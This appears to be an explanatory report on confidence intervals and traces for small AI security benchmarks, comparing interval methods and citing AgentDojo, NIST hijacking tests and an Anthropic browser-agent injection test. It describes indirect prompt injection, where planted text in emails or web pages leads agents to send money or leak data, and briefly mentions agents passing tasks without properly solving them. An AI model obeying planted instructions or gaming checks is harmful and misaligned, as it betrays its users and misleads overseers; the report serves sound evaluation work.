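# Confidence intervals and published traces for small AI security benchmarks

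## What a security benchmark counts and what a confidence interval says

A security benchmark for AI systems is a set of test items and a rule that decides whether an attack succeeded on each item. The headline figure is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of items on which the attack succeeded. Many of these benchmarks have only a few dozen to a few hundred items, so different items, or a second run of the same ones, could easily have produced a different rate. A confidence interval estimates the size of this chance variation. Traces, the full records of the runs, let outsiders check whether the reported successes and failures are genuine.

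The term "security benchmark" covers two kinds of test. One measures how often attacks make an AI system leak data, run a malicious program or write something its developer forbids. The other measures how often an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) completes a hacking exercise, such as breaking into a vulnerable server. Both produce a count of successes out of a number of tries, and the same statistics apply to both, but a low count has a different meaning in each. It suggests a robust system in the first kind, and in the second either a weak hacker or testers who didn't bring out a strong one's abilities.

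### From a case to a rate

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of attacks on agents. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker never talks to the agent directly, but places the malicious instruction in data that the agent reads while doing its job, such as an email or a web page. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. It is usually called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking.

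A case is one user task paired with one injection task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical blog from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this pair a "hijacking scenario". This report uses "case" so that "scenario" can refer to a setting or task that several cases share.

In a run, the agent gets the user's request, calls its tools, encounters the planted text in their output, and continues until it stops. A short program then inspects the environment to determine whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money left the account and went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred code to a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent may well hijack a judge that reads the same text. The attack success rate (ASR) over cases is the number of cases in which the attack succeeded divided by the total number of cases.

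The first version of the benchmark crosses every user task with every injection task in the same environment. This gives 629 cases, with 40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the added cases are in the workspace. In the first version, the standard attack succeeded on 300 of the 629 cases against GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. That is a rate of 47.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.9 percentage points. The attack succeeded on 6 cases against Command-R+, a weaker model of the time.

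Six is poor evidence that Command-R+ had good defences. The model solved only about a quarter of the user tasks when nobody was attacking it, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works on them. The scoring rule also matters, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal with the right details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that a transfer to the wrong account therefore counts as a failed attack even if the agent was trying to obey the attacker. In that study's trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default instructions. The traces suggested that this was partly because the model often put off financial actions when the request left details open. The experimenters then switched to instructions telling the model that it had enough information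 to act and should not ask for clarification.

A trace holds everything from one run: the inputs, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results, and the scorer's output. It includes details of the run that a score of zero leaves out. Debenedetti and colleagues released the outputs and conversations of all their models along with the code.

### Why the counts are small

Most of the cost of a benchmark comes from writing its cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that specialised benchmarks need expert labour and so tend to stay at tens to hundreds of examples per task. They give examples from outside security: a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a set of around 300 problems on which more than 60 mathematicians collaborated. Security benchmarks have the same problem, since somebody has to build an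 environment such as a fake bank, fill it with plausible data, and write a check for every attacker goal.

Running the cases can be cheap (the full 629 cost about $35 on GPT-4o), but it becomes expensive when the attack has to search for a prompt that works. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts one widely used search method at 256,000 forward passes (single evaluations of the target model) per prompt at its default settings. It also reports that the common datasets for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests have 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often cut these to 159, 100, 50 or even 40. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of 155 cases on agent safety, checks repeated runs on 60 of the cases, because repeating all of them for every system would have taken far more runs.

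People then divide the total into categories, because an overall rate mixes attacks of very different difficulty and harm. In the original AgentDojo experiments on GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel task, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data, never succeeded. NIST makes the same point with a 57% average over five injection tasks, which included both sending a harmless email and running a malicious script. But each split leaves fewer cases in each category. *SkillSafetyBench*'s 60 repeated cases fall into 30 categories, an average of two each. *AutoDojo* (2026) splits AgentDojo results by environment and then by how vague the user's request is, and warns that the smaller groups are noisier.

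### What the 95% refers to

An invented benchmark of ordinary size has 100 cases, in 20 scenarios of 5 cases each, with one attempt per case. The attack succeeds on 20 cases against system A and on 12 against system B, so the attack success rate (ASR) over cases is 20% for A and 12% for B. A standard method gives A a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that is meant to contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions. Coverage is how often the method's intervals actually contain it, which may be less than 95% if the method is poor or its assumptions are wrong. Suppose A's true rate is 20%, and a thousand teams each write 100 fresh cases of the same sort and compute an interval from their own results. With good coverage, about 950 of the intervals contain 20%. One of the other teams might see 11 successes and report an interval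 of about 6% to 19%. That interval doesn't contain the true rate, so it would be wrong to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in it.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often a long sequence of intervals from valid models would contain the truth, not the probability that any single interval does. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains this distinction, following Jerzy Neyman, who devised the intervals in the 1930s. Misreading them is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results. In one, more than 550 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Other researchers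 have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% figure is uncertain. Still, in studies of US medical residents and nursing faculty that used other questions about intervals, only about 12% to 46% of answers were right.

A related mistake is to expect 95% of future results to fall inside the current 95% interval. For an average, the review gives a figure closer to 83%, because the next result also varies by chance.

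A Bayesian credible interval contains the true rate with a stated probability, given a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. For 20 successes in 100 and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the credible interval is nearly the same as the 13% to 29% confidence interval above, so reading the confidence interval as a credible interval causes little error. The error is larger when the reader has other evidence, such as a thousand earlier cases of the same sort with a success rate of 5%.

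### New cases, or the same list again

The thousand teams each wrote fresh cases. That was a choice, and not everyone agrees with it.

Chance enters a benchmark result in two places: which cases the writers happened to write, and how the model happens to answer on a given run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions and shows that the two contributions add up. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack succeeds on a case. With $n$ independent cases and $R$ attempts on each, the variance of the observed rate is

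$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{R}\right).$$

The first term measures how much the cases differ from one another, and the second measures how much the model's results vary on a single case, so more attempts per case shrink only the second term.

System A's 20 successes could have come from very different mixtures of the two. For three of these mixtures, the table gives the expected count and its standard deviation, which is the typical distance of the count from its expected value.

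| How the 100 cases behave | Expected successes | Typical deviation, same 100 cases rerun | Typical deviation, 100 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 always succeed, 80 never do | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 succeed half the time, 60 never do | 20 | 3.2 | 4 |
| All succeed one time in five | 20 | 4 | 4 |

The last column assumes that new cases come from a population with the same mixture and are independent of each other. Cases from a shared scenario usually aren't independent.

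The top row illustrates the objection to putting any interval on such a rate. If every case either always or never succeeds, every rerun gives 20, so there seems to be no sampling error to measure. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, works out the extreme version, in which half the problems are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail. The ordinary calculation then gives a wide interval for a number with no sampling noise.

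Real evaluations can come close to this. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word and so answers almost the same way every time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a low but nonzero temperature. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Evidence from security is thinner. In *SkillSafetyBench*'s three runs of the same 60 cases, 27 of the 30 categories varied by at most one success, but a category has only two cases on average, so a difference of one is large.

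The objection is arithmetically right, but few people read a security benchmark to learn about those 100 cases. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its email wants to know about attacks that aren't on the list, and an estimate for those still depends on which cases happened to be written. Beyer and colleagues therefore treat even a fully deterministic model's results as a matter of chance. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the success rate on new prompts of the same kind is 41.7% to 58.3%. Lowering the temperature doesn't make this kind of estimate more precise. In an example of Miller's, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total variance for a single run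 unchanged.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all the items that might have been on it "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ clearly on the list without differing clearly on the wider set of items, as NIST's announcement of the report notes. Zhou and colleagues mixed up the two targets when they pooled all five runs of every problem as if they were separate problems. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed list.

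The fixed list is sometimes the right target. Ye's examples are reporting a score on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. It is also the right target for a security team that has patched a system against 100 known attacks and wants to know whether the patch stops those 100. That team needs at least two attempts per case, since a single run can't distinguish the rows of the table. For most other readers of an ASR, the wider population is the sensible default, and whoever publishes the interval should state which target it is for.

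One weakness of the default is that people write the security cases they think of rather than drawing them at random. Zhou and colleagues call the population reading of their own data an idealisation, even though their problems came from a defined window of releases. Attackers also adapt. In AgentDojo's workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on some of the user tasks and tried them on others they had held back, where the success rate was 81%. An interval around the 11% applies to the old attack on more cases and doesn't bound the success rate of a new attack.

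## Computing an interval for one attack success rate

Five common methods give similar 95% intervals for system B's 12 successes in 100 cases, with lower ends between 5.6% and 7.0% and upper ends between 18.4% and 20.0%. The methods differ more at lower counts, where many security results lie, and the best-known one gives very poor intervals there.

All five need only the number of successes $k$ and the number of cases $n$, and all start from the binomial distribution. This model treats each case as an independent draw from a wide population of cases, with the same probability $p$ that the attack succeeds. The probability of exactly $k$ successes is then

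$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here every case counts as independent, even if it shares a scenario with others. The section on related cases drops that assumption.

### The Wald interval

The observed rate $\hat p = k/n$ varies from test to test with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve as $n$ grows, so in about 95% of large tests it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. Nobody knows $p$, so the Wald interval puts the observed rate in its place:

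$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For system B the estimated standard deviation, called the standard error, is 3.25 percentage points, and the interval runs from 5.6% to 18.4%.

This substitution causes trouble when a test happens to produce too few successes. The observed rate is then too low, and the standard error computed from it is too small, so the interval is too narrow just when the estimate is off. With 1 success in 40 cases, the interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%. The lower end is negative for one, two or three successes whenever a benchmark has 14 or more cases. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though 40 failed attacks don't prove that no attack could work. (The next section covers zero counts.)

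Some software, such as the Python function *proportion_confint* in statsmodels, hides this symptom by clipping the normal-approximation interval to the range from 0 to 1. For 1 success in 40, a reader would see "0% to 7.3%". Clipping doesn't fix the more serious error, which is that the upper end is too low. The other methods put it between 11% and 13%.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a way around the substitution in 1927. Take a candidate value for the true rate, work out the standard deviation that this candidate implies, and keep the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations. The interval is the set of all candidates kept:

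$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For system B this gives 7.0% to 19.8%. We can check the lower end by assuming a true rate of 7%. A test of 100 cases would then produce 7 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.55, and 12 successes is 1.96 standard deviations above that average. The same check shows that the Wald interval is too low at both ends. Its lower end is 5.6%, but at that rate 12 successes would be nearly 2.8 standard deviations too many. It also excludes a true rate of 19%, at which 12 successes would be only 1.8 standard deviations too few.

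The centre of the Wilson interval is $(k+z^2/2)/(n+z^2)$. Since $z^2$ is close to 4, this is almost the rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into a teaching shortcut that adds two of each and then applies the Wald formula to the new totals. System B becomes 14 of 104, with an interval of 6.9% to 20.0%. The shortcut's lower limit can still fall slightly below zero (it is −0.6% for 1 success in 40), while the Wilson interval's can't.

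Several recent AI studies use the Wilson interval because their rates are close to 0% or 100%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer forbids. It uses the interval because near-perfect attacks and near-perfect defences are both common. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audits tasks that agents passed without properly solving them. It uses the interval because the groups of tasks were small and many of the rates were close to zero.

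### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Wilson's method still approximates the binomial distribution by a normal curve. Clopper and Pearson (1934) dropped the approximation and added up the binomial probabilities themselves. The lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$P(X\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le k\mid p_U)=0.025.$$

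Software solves these using the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The lower end is the 2.5% point of Beta$(k,\,n-k+1)$ and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta$(k+1,\,n-k)$. If there are no successes, the lower end is 0. For system B, the interval is 6.4% to 20.0%.

This interval's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and usually higher. Statisticians call it "exact", which misleads people into thinking that the coverage is exactly 95%. Successes come in whole numbers, so the tail probabilities change in jumps and usually can't equal 2.5% at a given true rate. The method keeps each tail probability at or below 2.5%.

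### Credible intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian credible interval depends on the prior and is easy to calculate with a beta prior. If the prior is Beta$(a,b)$, the posterior, which is the distribution after the test, is Beta$(k+a,\,n-k+b)$. The 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The prior acts like $a$ extra successes and $b$ extra failures.

Two priors are standard when there is little earlier evidence. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible and adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), adds half of each and puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives a 14% probability that the true rate is below 5%, compared with 5% under the uniform prior.

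| Method | 12 of 100 | 1 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 5.6% to 18.4% | −2.3% to 7.3% |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.4% to 20.0% | 0.1% to 13.2% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0.6% to 12.9% |
| Credible, Jeffreys prior | 6.7% to 19.4% | 0.3% to 11.1% |

The choice between the two priors moves the ends by less than half a percentage point with 100 cases, but it moves the upper end by almost two points with 1 success in 40, because one extra success is a large addition to a count of one. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Jeffreys interval alongside Wilson's for 40 cases or fewer. They also show that it always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval and is roughly that interval with the excess caution removed. When there are no successes, they set its lower end to 0, because it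 would otherwise start above 0 and miss very small true rates.

An informative prior can make a far larger difference. Suppose a team has already run 1,000 similar cases, with 50 successes, and adds them to a uniform prior. After system B's 12 successes in 100, the credible interval is 4.4% to 7.2%, which excludes B's observed rate of 12%. If the old cases resemble the new ones, this is the better estimate. But 12 successes would be surprising at a true rate of 5%, and stronger new attacks may be the likelier explanation. Attackers change their methods, as NIST's hijacking tests showed, so old results are a risky prior for new attacks. A published interval should use a weak prior and appear beside the counts, so that readers can combine the counts with other evidence they trust.

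In Python, SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* computes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and SciPy's beta distribution gives the credible one:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

k, n = 12, 100
result = binomtest(k, n)
print(result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson"))  # 0.070 to 0.198
print(result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact"))   # 0.064 to 0.200
print(beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5).interval(0.95))    # Jeffreys: 0.067 to 0.194
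```

SciPy's default method is "exact", so anyone who wants the Wilson interval has to specify it. A third option, "wilsoncc", adds a continuity correction that makes the Wilson interval about as conservative as Clopper-Pearson.

### Counting the coverage

Calculating the coverage of these methods doesn't require simulation. With 50 cases there are 51 possible counts, and each has a known interval and, for a given true rate, a known probability. The coverage at that rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain it.

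Suppose the true rate is 2%. The table lists the counts that matter, with the intervals that contain 2% in bold.

| Successes in 50 | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 0% to 0% | **0% to 7.1%** | **0% to 7.1%** |
| 1 | 37.2% | **−1.9% to 5.9%** | **0.4% to 10.5%** | **0.1% to 10.6%** |
| 2 | 18.6% | **−1.4% to 9.4%** | **1.1% to 13.5%** | **0.5% to 13.7%** |
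| 3 | 6.1% | **−0.6% to 12.6%** | 2.1% to 16.2% | **1.3% to 16.5%** |
| 4 | 1.5% | **0.5% to 15.5%** | 3.2% to 18.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | **1.7% to 18.3%** | 4.3% to 21.4% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | none | none | none |
| **Coverage** | | **64%** | **92%** | **98%** |

The Wald interval misses the true rate more than a third of the time, almost always because the test found no successes. The Wilson interval's coverage is slightly below 95% because three successes put its lower end at 2.1%, just above the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval still contains the true rate at three successes, which raises its coverage above 95%. No choice of success counts would give exactly 95% coverage, since the probability of getting exactly three successes is 6%. The uniform-prior credible interval contains the true rate for the same counts as the Wilson interval, and the Jeffreys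 interval does so for the same counts as Clopper-Pearson.

The simple bootstrap does no better than the Wald interval. It draws $n$ verdicts at random from the observed ones, with replacement, computes the rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates. For yes-or-no verdicts, this simulates a binomial distribution whose true rate is $\hat p$, so it makes the same substitution as the Wald interval. For system B, the bootstrap gives about 6% to 19%. If all 50 verdicts are failures, every resample is all failures, and the interval is a point at zero. At a true rate of 2%, that happens in 36.4% of tests, so neither method can have coverage above 63.6%, however many resamples the computer draws.

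Adding cases doesn't steadily improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated that, at a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because one success in 591 cases gives an upper end of 0.5006%, just high enough to include the true rate, while one success in 592 gives 0.4997%. About 15% of tests have exactly one success, and at 592 cases their intervals no longer contain the true rate. Common textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe don't prevent this sort of failure. One rule requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures, but coverage can still fall to about 87% at true rates that satisfy it, even in very large samples.

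The total number of cases is a poor guide to whether the Wald and Wilson intervals will agree. AgentDojo is a large benchmark by the standards of the field, with 629 cases, but the attack on Command-R+ succeeded on only 6 of them. Because there were so few successes, the Wald interval (0.2% to 1.7%) differs from the Wilson interval (0.4% to 2.1%).

### The simulation by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova

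Advice to evaluators of language models was divided for a while. In 2024 Miller recommended computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and extending the interval 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean. For yes-or-no scores, this gives the Wald interval. Miller considered the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases because the theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance. In 2025 Bowyer and colleagues tested how well such intervals work on small benchmarks.

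They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for 80,000 sets in all. They computed intervals for each set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate (their coverage). The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage at the small sizes. The Wilson and uniform-prior credible intervals stayed close to it at all four. The Clopper-Pearson intervals exceeded their stated coverage and were wider than necessary. Another method could also match the actual coverage of the Wald and bootstrap intervals with a narrower interval.

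Agresti and Coull had already calculated average coverage over the same even spread of true rates, so their figures give the size of the effect at the 95% level:

| Method | 5 cases | 30 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 64.1% | 87.5% | 92.2% |
| Wilson | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99.0% | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Using the slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution instead of 1.96, a common remedy for small samples, raises the Wald figure at 100 cases only to 92.6%.

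The credible interval did well partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. They therefore repeated the experiment with true rates from three other distributions. The credible intervals were then too wide at the smallest sizes, but this problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its success in the main experiment is more informative.

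The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Miller assumes a benchmark with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works for benchmarks with thousands. Even in the low hundreds, relying on it may do little harm if the rate is moderate. One of Miller's illustrations has 164 questions and a score of about 84%. For 137 of 164, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. Miller's formula also has the advantage of working for partial scores, while the Wilson formula works only for yes-or-no verdicts. But an attack success rate is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, so the Wilson interval can be used and takes no extra work to compute.

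The even spread of true rates is a bigger worry for security. Only 5% of the simulated rates would lie below 5%, whereas results for well-defended systems often do. The follow-up experiments come somewhat closer. One used rates clustered around 17%, and another fixed the rate at 95%, which is equivalent to 5% because all these methods treat successes and failures alike. Neither reaches 1% or 2%. Enumerating every count for a benchmark of 100 cases fills the gap:

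| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 20% | 93% | 94% | 97% |

The Wald interval's coverage averages 92% but is only 63% at a true rate of 1%. The simulation provides stronger evidence against the Wald interval in security than in general, and slightly weaker evidence for the Wilson interval.

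At a true attack success rate of 5%, the Wald interval misses the true rate in about 12% of tests. In nearly all of those, the whole interval lies below 5%, which makes the system look safer than it is. The Wilson interval misses in about 3.4% of tests, mostly by lying too high. If the benchmark instead measures an agent's hacking ability, the same Wald error makes the agent look less capable than it is, which also understates the risk.

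### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

With the Wald interval ruled out, the remaining choice is between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. It depends on whether the interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time or about 95% of the time on average. Clopper-Pearson meets the 95% minimum at every possible true rate. Wilson comes close to 95% on average over the possible rates, but falls below it at some of them.

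Agresti and Coull argue for judging an interval by its average coverage rather than its worst case. They suggest that most people who use intervals take 95% to mean how often the intervals contain the true value over many different problems. With 50 cases, Wilson's coverage lies between 93% and 97% for about 94% of all possible true rates, compared with about 62% for Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone strictly requires guaranteed coverage of at least 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reported that practitioners had largely ignored such advice and that exact intervals were widely used.

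At the benchmark sizes common in security, the Clopper-Pearson interval is only modestly wider than the Wilson interval. For system B, the widths are 13.7 and 12.8 points. Narrowing the Clopper-Pearson interval to the Wilson width would take roughly 14 more cases, which is real extra work but not enough to decide between the methods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed the coverage of the main formulas and concluded that all but the Wald interval are reasonable, with a preference for Agresti and Coull's method.

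The coverage of Wilson's interval can fall well below its stated level at the low rates that matter in security. One success in 100 cases gives an interval of 0.18% to 5.4%. If the true rate is slightly below 0.18%, any test with at least one success produces an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. This happens in about 16% of tests, so coverage drops to 84%. With more cases, the drop occurs at a lower true rate but is about as large. Agresti and Coull found a minimum coverage of 83.5% with 10 cases and 83.8% with 100. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) is therefore too generous in stating that Wilson's coverage stays near its stated level with as few as three runs, even at extreme rates. With three runs and a true rate of 6%, coverage is 83%.

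With 100 cases, coverage falls below 90% mainly for true rates between about 0.1% and 0.18%, and 100 cases are too few to tell such rates apart anyway. When the interval misses these rates, it lies above them, so it overstates the danger. When there is exactly one success, anyone who cares about the lower end can replace it with $0.051/n$, which is 0.05% for 100 cases. This raises the worst coverage to about 90%.

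Brown and colleagues' paper appeared with comments from other statisticians, some of whom defended the guarantee of at least 95% coverage. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as just as bad as too little. They also pointed out that newer exact methods, such as one by Blyth, Still and Casella, have the same guarantee as Clopper-Pearson but give narrower intervals. With 25 cases, intervals from two such methods were on average at most 2.5 points wider than the Jeffreys interval, and they were narrower than Wilson's for true rates below 10%. Brown and colleagues replied that the extra width could still reach 8% to 10% of the interval's length, which they didn't consider negligible.

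Their other reply matters more for security benchmarks. A guarantee holds only if the model behind it is correct, and most statistical models are approximations. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes nearly perfect, but that is unlikely for an AI security benchmark, because people choose the cases by hand, several cases share a scenario, and the judge makes mistakes. Any of these can lower the real coverage of a Clopper-Pearson interval below 95%. The extra point of width gives some protection, although it was not designed for those errors.

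The Wilson interval is the better default for ordinary reporting, such as a results table or a chart with dozens of rates. It contains the true rate about as often as stated, and anyone can check its formula. The Jeffreys interval is nearly interchangeable with it, but has an advantage when only one end matters. Brown and colleagues note that the two ends of a 95% Wilson interval don't each miss 2.5% of the time. Its errors on one side offset those on the other, whereas each end of the Jeffreys interval is more accurate on its own. Someone who wants to state a probability that the true rate is below some limit needs a credible interval in any case.

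Clopper-Pearson suits a decision with a fixed threshold, where one side has promised the other to keep the chance of a wrong pass below a set level. Suppose a customer will accept system B only if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 20%. B passes with the Wilson interval, which has an upper end of 19.8%, but fails with Clopper-Pearson, which has an upper end of 20.02%. A vendor who can choose the formula after seeing the count will choose Wilson, so the two sides should agree on the method before the test.

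## What zero successful attacks can and cannot show

When no attack succeeds, the observed ASR and the lower end of any sensible interval are both 0%. A short formula gives the upper end, which is how high the true rate could be given that result.

### The rule of three

Suppose the invented benchmark's 100 attacks all fail against a third system. If the true rate were 1%, each attack would fail with probability 0.99, and all 100 would fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so a clean result would be no surprise. At a true rate of 2% the probability of a clean result is 13%, and at 3% it is just under 5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. For $n$ independent cases,

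$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 100 cases, the bound is 2.95%.

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p_U)=-2.996$. For small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is close to $3/n$. This approximation, called the rule of three, is always slightly higher than the exact bound. Drug-safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

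| Cases, all clean | One-sided 95% bound | 3/n | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.2% |

A test needs 299 cases with no successful attacks to support a claim that the attack success rate is below 1%, since 298 give an upper bound of 1.0002%. A claim of "below 5%" needs 59 such cases, and "below 0.1%" needs 2,995. If one attack succeeds, "below 1%" needs 473 cases in total.

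The $n$ in the formula is the number of cases in which the event could have happened, which may be much smaller than the size of the benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of prompt injection against coding agents, reports no false positives for any model in any run. Only 10 of its 45 samples are free of attacks, so the upper bound on the false positive rate is 26%.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

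A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end. If no attack succeeds in $n$ cases, the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. The Wilson interval's upper end is nearly the same, at 3.7% for 100 cases. An upper end below 1% on the Clopper-Pearson interval requires 368 cases with no successful attack.

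The one-sided bound suits a reader who only wants to know how high the rate could be. But if a results table gives two-sided intervals for the other systems, the system with no successes should have one too. Switching to the one-sided bound only after seeing a zero can raise the total risk of missing the true rate above 5%.

People do confuse one-sided and two-sided bounds. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a 2026 study of hospital patients, gives $3/n$ as the bound for each of its zero counts but describes the bounds as two-sided. The numerator also changes with the confidence level. A one-sided 99% bound is $1-0.01^{1/n}$, or about $4.6/n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an adjustable formula over the rule of three for this reason.

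The Wald interval is unusable here because its standard error is zero whenever all the verdicts agree. It gives "0% to 0%" for three clean cases and for 3,000. Bowyer and colleagues found such collapsed intervals in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. Twenty clean cases are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%.

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same upper bound as the exact formula. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible bound is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which equals the exact bound for a test with one more clean case. For 100 cases it is 2.9%.

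### Two results from Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic reported zero successful attacks in a prompt injection test of an agent that uses a web browser. The result appears in the system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in 2026. The test had 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who are paid to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. The attacker made ten attempts in each environment. Anthropic calls the environments scenarios, but this report calls them cases because each is counted as a single test item.

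Anthropic ran the test with and without "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode checks incoming data for planted instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 cases.

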